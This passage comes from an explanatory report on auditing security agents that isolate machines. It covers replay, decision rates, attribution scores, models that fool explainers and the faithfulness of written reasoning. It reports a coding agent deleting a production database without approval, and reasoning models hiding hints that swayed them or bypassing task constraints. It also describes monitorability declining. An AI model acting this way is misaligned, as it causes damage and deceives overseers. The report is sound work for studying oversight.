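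Newer methods add much less delay. Xin and colleagues keep the faster routines but stop the batch from influencing which one the server selects. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal service, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Qi and colleagues protect only chosen requests by fixing the shape of the batch around them. One of their two variants took 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size. They tested models of at most 14 billion parameters on one or two chips.

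If these results hold for larger models, overhead is a weak argument against using repeatable output for decisions as rare and disruptive as isolating a machine. But the operator or vendor must turn on repeatable output before the agent makes the decision. If the original run used ordinary batching, a deterministic replay will give the same answer each time, but not necessarily the original one.

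### How to read a decision rate

If an auditor cannot replay the decision exactly, they can run the agent many times on the recorded input and count how often it makes each decision. Suppose an operator gives an agent the invented rule as a written instruction, and the auditor runs the agent 200 times (also an invented figure) on each version of the input.

| Input | Runs that isolate the machine |
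|---|---|
| Full record | 184 (92%) |
| Without A | 180 (90%) |
| Without A and B | 20 (10%) |
| Without C | 12 (6%) |

The gap between 92% and 90% is no evidence that A mattered, because two sets of 200 runs could easily differ by five points by chance. The drop to 10% shows that the alerts mattered together, so overdetermination can hide a signal's influence here, as it did with the fixed rule. The effect of removing C is also far too large to be due to chance.

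The 92% measures how consistently this agent isolates the machine when given this evidence, not the probability that the machine was compromised. An agent that always mistakes a bulk file migration for ransomware would isolate the server in all 200 runs. If the rate were 55%, the agent would have left the machine connected in almost half the runs, and an operator could hardly claim that the evidence had determined the outcome. Even a high rate describes the agent's general behaviour, so the auditor still can't say for certain what caused the decision in the one run that actually isolated the machine.

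Repeated runs need more stored data than a single replay. On its tenth run, an agent may search for something it did not search for originally, and a record of the original search results will not contain the answer. The auditor therefore needs a copy of all the data the agent could have searched. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) makes this more manageable by giving each agent one read-only store of telemetry and a limited number of queries. It also saves the queries and the exchanges with the model. A separate fixed program decides whether to accept the agent's report, so an auditor can replay that decision exactly and repeat only the model's work.

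In 18 trials against a simulated attack, their agents blocked the attacker 13 times, four times produced a report that the program rejected, and once decided not to act. The trials used two different agents, so these counts do not measure how often one agent changes its decision on identical input. Elastic, which sells security software, says in its post *The future of governing AI agents* that the same alert and context can lead to different escalation decisions, but gives no rate. It recommends testing an agent on cases with known answers while removing one component at a time, such as its knowledge base. This would show which components help on average, but not which signal caused a particular isolation.

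### Proof that a particular model ran

A vendor may refuse to let an outsider run its model, or may falsely claim that an old version produced a result. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check the vendor's claim without seeing the model's weights. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. After a decision, it generates a short proof that the model with this fingerprint produces the recorded output from the recorded input. If someone changed a laptop's score from 0.71 to 0.91, they could not feasibly produce a valid proof for the false score.

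Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. In 2026, that makes proofs realistic mainly for small models, such as a modest set of decision trees, and probably still impractical for routine use with a large language model that reads thousands of lines of logs. Having a trusted third party rerun the model would take less computation, but Xin and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify a result this way when the output varies between runs. Repeatable output would remove that obstacle, though the third party would still need the weights and matching hardware.

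A proof of the original run doesn't show which signals affected the decision or whether they were true. But the vendor could also prove the result of a counterfactual test, for example that the same model leaves the machine connected when C is missing. If the model samples its words at random, the vendor must commit to the seed before the run. Otherwise the vendor could run the model a hundred times and prove only the result it preferred.

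## What attribution scores show about a decision

A classifier that reads thirty signals allows more than a billion counterfactual tests, too many to run in practice. Attribution methods condense many such tests, or an estimate of them, into one number per signal. For example, an analyst might read that a suspicious command contributed 41% of the verdict and the hour of the day 9%. The meaning of these percentages depends on how the method calculated them, so they may not explain why the software isolated the machine.

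### How Shapley values divide a decision

The best-known attribution method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the signals and the payout is the system's output. The method starts with no signals, adds them one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order. A signal's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all the orders.

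The invented rule from the previous section isolates a machine if it has a new outbound connection (C) and at least one of two alerts (A or B). All three were present, which allows six orders:

| Order of adding the signals | Signal that triggers isolation |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C triggers the isolation in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

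φ(i) = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of signals, S is any group of signals that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v is the output when only that group is present. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Adding A changes the output only when the group is C alone. The output then goes from 0 to 1, and this case has a weight of 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or 1/6.

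According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Shapley values are, with suitable settings, the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score can't fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. But calculating them exactly requires the output for every combination of inputs, so the widely used software package SHAP usually estimates them from a sample.

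### Integrated gradients and LIME

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It starts from a baseline input, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. At each point it measures how steeply the output rises with each signal, and it adds up these slopes along the way:

score of j = (x(j) − x′(j)) × average slope of the output in direction j between x′ and x

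Here x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. The invented rule has no slopes, but an auditor could replace it with the smooth formula c × (a + b − a × b), where a, b and c can each take any value from 0 to 1. The scores are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley values. The formula c × (the smaller of 1 and a + b) gives the same decision for every real machine, but its scores are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The difference comes entirely from how the two formulas treat fractional values, such as half an alert, which no machine can produce.

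LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single case. It makes random variations of the case, usually by switching signals off, and runs the real model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the signals to the results, giving more influence to variations that resemble the original, and reports the weights as scores. For the invented rule, using all eight combinations with equal influence, C gets 3/4 and each alert gets 1/4. The scores are slopes rather than shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1, as they do here.

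### What question each score answers

| Method | Question | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Does removing this signal alone cancel the isolation? | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | Averaged over every order, how much does adding this signal change the output? | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Integrated gradients | As all signals grow together from the baseline, how much of the change comes through this one? | 2/3 or 3/4 | 1/6 or 1/8 | 1/6 or 1/8 |
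| LIME | In a simple approximation around this case, how steeply does the output rise with this signal? | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These methods don't check whether a signal was true. A false alert gets the same score as a true one because the model treats them alike. They also don't measure how good the evidence was. C "contributed most" because the rule always requires it, even though healthy machines open new connections all day. In *SoK* (2022), a study of explanations in security software, the security expert who tried several explanation methods noticed the same gap and asked why the model had picked those features as its top predictors.

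A small contribution can also change the decision. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.01 and adds 0.60 for a malware alert, 0.33 for a new startup program and 0.02 for the hour of day. The total is 0.96, just above the 0.95 cut-off for disconnecting the machine. The hour would come last in a report that ranked the inputs, but without it the total would have been 0.94 and the machine would have stayed connected.

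### Why the choice of baseline matters

To calculate a Shapley value, someone has to define what the system sees when a signal is absent. In the example above, "absent" meant switched off. SHAP instead usually fills the gap with values from a comparison group, such as the training data. Suppose that no machine in this group has either alert, but some have new outbound connections:

| Share of comparison machines with a new connection | C | A | B |
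|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Half | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rule and the isolated machine are the same in every row. In the last row, C scores zero, even though the software would not have isolated the machine without C. A vendor who wanted to emphasise the alerts could choose a busy comparison group, while a customer's expert could choose a quiet one, and both would have calculated the scores correctly.

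This can reasonably be defended. Each row answers a legitimate question about what distinguished this machine from a particular group, and if every machine has a new connection, C does not distinguish this one. But the defence works only if the report states the comparison group, and a bare percentage leaves it out. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit for inputs that largely duplicate each other, where exact Shapley scores vary with the rule for filling in missing inputs.

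Filling gaps this way can also produce the kind of unrealistic input that makes a counterfactual test hard to interpret, such as a malware alert from one laptop combined with a list of running programs from another.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions attribution scores can be no more useful than guessing. For example, suppose a classifier's output rises with the number of failed logins up to ten, then falls slowly, because thousands of failures usually come from a misconfigured script. The output is 0.8 for a machine with 15 failed logins and 0 for a machine with none. If failed logins are the only input, any method whose scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs gives that input a score of +0.8. An analyst might conclude that more failed logins would make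 the machine look more suspicious, but because it already has more than ten, they would make it look less suspicious.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had alone. Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around its actual value, that the baseline extends beyond that neighbourhood, and that the type of model can behave one way near the case and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks can.

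Under these conditions, someone could pick any behaviour near the case and any score, and a model would exist that has both. Two models can therefore react in opposite ways to a small change and still give the input the same score. Someone who sees only the score and tries to tell them apart faces this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. A coin toss already reaches the limit, with 50% for both.

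A proof about every possible model might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks per dataset and calculated scores for 20 examples each. They then used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the slope at the actual input) sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

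Much of this is less damaging to an audit than it sounds. The theorem concerns small changes to an input, but an auditor usually wants to know what would have happened without an alert, which is closer to a comparison with a baseline. The theorem also does not cover inputs with only two values, such as an alert that either fired or didn't. Boosted decision trees, one of the methods Microsoft lists for attack disruption, have outputs that change in steps rather than smoothly, so they do not fit the theorem's assumptions as stated. Most attribution methods also give correct answers for linear models.

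These replies limit where the theorem applies, but they give no evidence that the scores are right in the remaining cases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. In their example, with ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% reaction to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. A small classifier can complete that many runs quickly, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an auditor of a large classifier would still need a way to choose what to test.

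### Signals that duplicate each other

Several papers since then have examined correlated inputs, which are common in security because one command can set off many alerts. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when two inputs carry the same information, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every input. Equally accurate models may rely on either input, so retraining with a different random seed can reverse the two inputs' order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not that the assumptions fit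 a given detector.

This instability matters less for a single isolation than one might expect from the headline figure, because only one version of the model made the decision and, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, SHAP can calculate correct Shapley values for that version. The problem arises when a vendor attributes this month's isolation to alert A and next month's, on the same evidence, to alert B. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which reduces reversals to below 1%. That would help someone studying what detectors of this type generally rely on, but it is unsuitable for auditing one decision, because the average describes models that did not make it.

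An auditor can also score duplicates as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. If an auditor groups A and B in the invented rule, the group gets 1/2 and C gets 1/2. A and B had a combined score of only 1/3 when scored separately, so the choice of grouping also changes C's share.

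*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) disputes whether Shapley values measure importance at all. It constructs examples, including a model with only two inputs, in which it argues that exact Shapley scores are misleading. It also argues that the SHAP software makes the problem worse because it only approximates those scores. Because the examples are constructed, they can't show how often this happens in working detectors.

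### Tests on security models

Before 2019, explanation methods had received little attention in security. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues tested six of them on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. SHAP, LIME and a security-specific method called LEMNA only needed to query the network. The other three needed access to its internals: plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network layer by layer.

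The methods often disagreed. For the vulnerability detector, each produced a different list of the ten most important features. In one example, integrated gradients marked a function call as evidence of a vulnerability, while LIME marked the same call as evidence against one.

Methods that rely on random variations also gave inconsistent results. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped. On average, LIME's lists shared about 35% of their features and SHAP's about 28%. The methods with access to the network's internals gave identical results every time.

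To test accuracy, the researchers set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its classification fell. Integrated gradients and LRP did best, and SHAP did worst. The test is sensible, but the altered files may not resemble any real file, a weakness the test shares with the methods it evaluates.

Harmless cases were often impossible to explain because LIME and SHAP learn from variations that change the verdict, and switching off features of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. With one of the Android detectors, fewer than 5% of the variations changed the verdict for 69% of harmless apps. An auditor who asks why the software failed to isolate a compromised machine might face the same problem.

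A later test on real alerts produced a different ranking. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, used 60 days of alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, then explained 2,000 of its verdicts. To measure faithfulness, they replaced random groups of inputs with baseline values and calculated the correlation between the change in output and the group's total score, with 1 being perfect.

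| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 |

Integrated gradients, the most accurate method in 2019, came last. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, came first. Warnecke and colleagues had left it out because they considered it closely related to integrated gradients. The studies used different networks and different measures, so both results may be right. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method ranked highly in a published study will be faithful for another detector.

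Kalakoti and colleagues also checked whether the scores were higher for five features that the centre's analysts had named as important. They call this reliability, but it measures agreement with the analysts' expectations. If the network had relied on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation would have failed the test. One of the five features was the output of another program, which labels groups of alerts as typical or unusual. A high score for that feature doesn't explain why the other program chose its label.

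It is better to test the explanation of each decision directly. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains a graph-based detector, does this with two counterfactual tests. Removing the part of the graph that the explanation identified reduced the predicted probability of an attack by 0.82, so that part was mostly necessary to the verdict. Keeping only that part reduced the probability by 0.15, so it was also nearly sufficient.

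Errors in an explanation do more harm when software acts on the explanation. The research system xNIDS turns explanations of intrusion alerts into blocking rules, so a score that attributes an alert to the wrong property could cause a firewall to block the wrong traffic. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conversion by learning executable rules from normal traffic and using the same rules for detection and explanation.

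### How the scores expose bad habits

The most useful result of the 2019 study by Warnecke and colleagues was that networks in all four tasks had learned artefacts, meaning accidental patterns in the training data. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has little to do with security. The vulnerability detector responded to semicolons and brackets. One of the Android detectors treated a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as signs of a harmless app, although malware often has all three.

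All four networks had looked accurate, and the PDF detector scored 99.4% on its test files. The accuracy tests couldn't expose the artefacts, because the test files came from the same collections as the training files and contained the same artefacts. The hypothetical classifier that isolates machines because it is 3 a.m. could also pass such a test, and a high attribution score for the hour would be the first sign of the problem.

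Features that look sensible need checking too. The PDF detector relied most on the number of JavaScript elements, which makes sense because attackers often use them. These elements appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 15. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the presence of JavaScript alone raises the chance that a file is malicious to only about 0.15%. An attacker could also evade the detector by leaving JavaScript out or disguising it. The score correctly shows that the network relied on JavaScript, but it doesn't show whether JavaScript was enough evidence.

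### Models built to mislead an explainer

A vendor may have a reason to hide what its model relies on. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which explain a decision by testing the model on random variations of the input. These variations differ so much from real data that software can recognise them. The vendor can use a biased model for real cases and send the variations to a harmless substitute, so the explanation describes the substitute.

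An outsider would struggle to install such a switch in someone else's detector, but a vendor that runs the model on its own servers could do it easily. Proof that the same program handled both kinds of input would not reveal the switch, because it is part of the program. An auditor would do better to use realistic test cases, such as recorded events from other machines with one detail changed, because the software can't easily distinguish them from normal work.

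Intruders can attack explanations too. In published attacks on image classifiers, small edits to a picture changed the verdict but barely affected the explanation, or changed the explanation but not the verdict. Warnecke and colleagues caution that such attacks are harder in security, where a feature is often either on or off and careless changes can break a program.

Some explanations are misleading even when nobody has attacked them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recalculated the attribution scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. Some popular methods for explaining image classifiers failed this check. An auditor with access to the model can run it in a few minutes, but it catches only the worst explanations.

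An auditor without that access can train a copy on the vendor's answers and explain the copy. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, the top ten features of copy and original overlapped by about 55% for the PDF detector and about 70% for an Android detector. This was better than the agreement between most query-only methods, but an explanation of the copy could still miss the feature that mattered.

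### A reinforcement-learning defender that its makers could not read

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested reinforcement-learning policies that take machines out of use. They ran the tests on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker tried to spread for two hours while simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender could wait, power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

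The researchers trained the policies in a simulator. They penalised the defender for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender took out of use, with half the penalty for blocking a machine as for powering it off. They compared the policies with a fixed rule that acted on every sign of attack, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in reading logs. The table gives average penalties with the simulated employees present, and lower is better.

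| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that takes a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Policy trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Policy trained with some false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The policy trained with false alerts did best among the automated defenders that acted, though its results against the exploring attacker varied widely. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to lower penalties than any automated defence, because the attacker captured few valuable machines and the defenders kept shutting down healthy ones. The ranking depends on the penalties the researchers set, and five people are too few for a precise comparison. Nyberg and colleagues say the approach is far from practical because it is too sensitive to false alerts.

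The researchers could see what their policies did but could not directly see why. They suggest that the policy trained without false alerts also acted on events at related machines, whereas the fixed rule responded only to events on the machine itself. If they are right, an event on a server might lead the policy to isolate a related laptop that had raised no alert. That could be a sound response to the attacker's likely next move or a flawed pattern learned from the simulator.

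Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate one policy. The policy sees types of machine and the relations between them, but not machine names, so it can work on networks of different sizes. The tree, however, took facts about particular machines as its input. A question such as "is the payroll server under attack?" can't express a general pattern such as acting on any server next to a compromised one. They concluded that the tree did not fully represent the policy, and left a better translation to later work.

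Single decisions would be easier to audit. The policies in this study had no memory. They read past events from a database at each step and always chose the same action for the same input. An auditor could therefore run counterfactual tests by deleting events from the database, using attribution scores to choose which ones. The results would show whether an event mattered to one decision, but would not explain the policy's general behaviour.

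Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that explanations produced after an action do not restrict what a defender may do. Their system instead calculates a score before it acts, based on the quality of the explanation, the sufficiency of the evidence and the agreement between two opposed policies. It uses this score to decide when to involve a person. On a public dataset, the full system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best of three earlier systems. This result concerns how well the system detects attacks and does not show whether its explanations are faithful.

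### What an auditor can infer from the scores

The usefulness of the scores depends on the decision-maker. For a fixed rule, they add nothing to the rule's text and can obscure it, since "C 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6" doesn't show that either alert would have been enough. They are most useful for a classifier with many inputs and one output. For a language-model agent, a method can score every word in a log, but each score measures a word's effect on the probability of one piece of output, and the decision to isolate may follow from hundreds of earlier pieces. Deleting a word to measure its effect can also change the sentence's meaning. An analyst might learn little from a list of these scores, as the highlighted semicolons in the vulnerability detector suggest.

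An auditor can test a suspicious attribution score by changing the input and rerunning the classifier. If the hour ranks high, for example, the auditor can set it to noon. If the classifier no longer isolates the machine, the rerun itself shows that the decision depended on the hour. If it still does, the score may have come from the choice of baseline or from an unrealistic combination of inputs.

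One test can't confirm a reassuring attribution score. Suppose the malware alert ranks first and the time of day last. A different comparison group might reverse that ranking, the time of day might still have pushed the total over the cut-off, and the alert might have been false. The vendor may also have tried several methods and submitted the most flattering result. The auditor can limit this by choosing the method and comparison group before seeing any scores, and can also test low-ranked inputs as well as high-ranked ones. Even if every test confirms that the malware alert caused the isolation, someone still has to examine the machine to find out whether it had malware.

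## Whether the system's written reasons can be believed

A language-model agent can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "I isolated this laptop because it contacted a known criminal server." An auditor can understand that sentence at once, unlike most lists of attribution scores.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on an accidental pattern or on evidence that doesn't support its answer. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, with methods that rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

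### Reasoning, reports and later answers

An agent that isolates a machine can produce three texts about the decision. Before acting, it may write out its reasoning about the evidence, often called a chain of thought. It may file a report with the action for the analyst who takes over. If someone later asks why it isolated the machine, it will write an answer.

The system's written reasons do not record the numerical activity that produced them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also argues that a faithful explanation would require making the decision separately from writing the explanation, whereas a language model does both by the same process.

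Reasoning that the model writes before it acts can influence the action. The model generates each word from the text that precedes it, including its own, so a sentence such as "the file is probably ransomware" becomes an input to the decision. A report written after the command to isolate a machine can't have caused that command, although it may repeat the reasoning accurately.

The later answer is the weakest evidence. It comes from a new run, perhaps on a newer version of the model, and the question can suggest a reply, as "Why did you cut off a healthy laptop?" does by implying a mistake. The agent may also have lost the original text. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the software around a long-running agent often replaces older material with a summary. The agent then has little more information than anyone else who reads that summary. If the full text survives, the same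 model can recompute much of its original activity from it, but the answer won't necessarily report that activity.

Other kinds of decision-making systems have this problem only when someone adds written explanations to them. A fixed rule can print a stock message, such as "isolated because alerts A and C occurred within ten minutes", which is faithful as long as it matches the rule. A classifier or a reinforcement-learning policy produces no text, so any explanation attached to its decision was written by another program. If that program is a language model, it may give reasons that the decision didn't depend on.

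### The PocketOS confession

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he called a written confession. Cursor is not a security tool, but the case resembles a disputed isolation because an agent took a damaging action without approval and its owner asked it why.

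Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reprints much of the agent's confession. The table lists the confession's main claims alongside the evidence that could test them.

| Claim in the confession | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a database volume | The cloud provider's record of the request |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The full conversation before the deletion |
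| It had not read the provider's documentation | A log of every page and file it opened |
| It broke rules it had been given | The text of its instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy | Reasoning written before the deletion, if any survives |

The cloud provider, Railway, has confirmed the deletion, and the next three claims would be easy to check with a complete record. But the rule about destructive actions that the agent quoted concerned commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, so whether deleting a database broke it is a matter of interpretation. The guess is the only claim about why the agent acted as it did, and no log of commands can confirm it.

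The confession also leaves out much of the explanation for the damage. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, far more than the work required. Railway's programming interface then deleted the volume immediately, although its website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Farrant, following Crane, writes that the agent deleted the database and then the backups, which sounds like two decisions, but Abdelwahab traces both effects to one request.

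Railway has an interest in how people understand the incident, but several of these details reflect badly on it, which makes them more credible. The company recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. An investigator who relied on the confession would have blamed the agent's carelessness and might not have fixed the token's excessive permissions or the missing delay.

Gizmodo's writer doubts that anyone should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately, and says such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. His suspicion is reasonable because developers train these models partly on people's approval, so an upset owner is likely to get a thorough apology whether or not its details are right.

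### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a known influence on the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

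In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so length did not indicate honesty. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

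Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. The five text hints produced 10,276 such cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint.

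Overall, 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly. The type of hint also made a large difference, and some of the hints resemble things an agent would meet in a security centre.

| Hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it | Similar influence on an isolation decision |
|---|---|---|
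| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | An earlier verdict on the same machine |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | A senior analyst's remark in the case notes |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | A label that another tool put on the alert |

An agent could therefore isolate a laptop because a senior analyst had written "looks like ransomware to me", but cite only the file activity as its reason. The exact rates are much less certain than the pattern. A second method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

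The test for influence is also imperfect because Young ran each question once with a given hint and once without. Some switches may have come from ordinary variation between runs, in which case the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly objects to treating a single run's output as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may arise because the instructions asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room for background. An auditor who receives only the agent's report may be missing the most informative text, so the decision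 record should also include the reasoning.

### When written reasoning is informative

The hint experiments measure how often explanations omit one particular influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then tried to predict the judgement on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

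gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. The results held when predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

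This is good evidence against dismissing written reasons altogether, but an average gain does not show that any single explanation is reliable. For the models whose rates the paper lists, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An isolation agent could likewise cite a general policy for one department's laptop and ignore it for another's. An auditor would have to compare the two reports to notice, because the first would look sound on its own.

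Written reasoning should be most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. An agent comparing forty logins with forty staff schedules to find a login that doesn't fit probably can't do this in a single pass through the network, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them. If one of those results is wrong, the conclusion will probably be wrong too, and an auditor can find the faulty step. Recognising the name of a well-known piece of malware doesn't require written steps, so a paragraph of reasoning about it may have had no effect on the conclusion.

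*Project Ariadne* (2026), a study of how to audit agents' reasoning, includes an example of written reasoning that had little effect on the agent's answer. The researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying that people cause climate change, and it still reached almost exactly its original conclusion. The accepted answer appears many times in training data, so the agent didn't need its reasoning to find it. This single case, on a familiar question, doesn't show how an agent would treat a false premise about an unfamiliar laptop.

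Written reasoning has also exposed real faults. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring its models' reasoning helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. In one OpenAI test, which sets coding tasks that can't be done within the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol often explicitly described its workaround as bypassing a constraint. An admitted shortcut deserves attention, because a model has little reason to invent one. It is much weaker evidence when the reasoning mentions nothing wrong, because the models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them.

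### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model can work out from a model's written text what that model did and what influenced it. It differs slightly from faithfulness, since an incomplete account can still reveal the fact a monitor is looking for.

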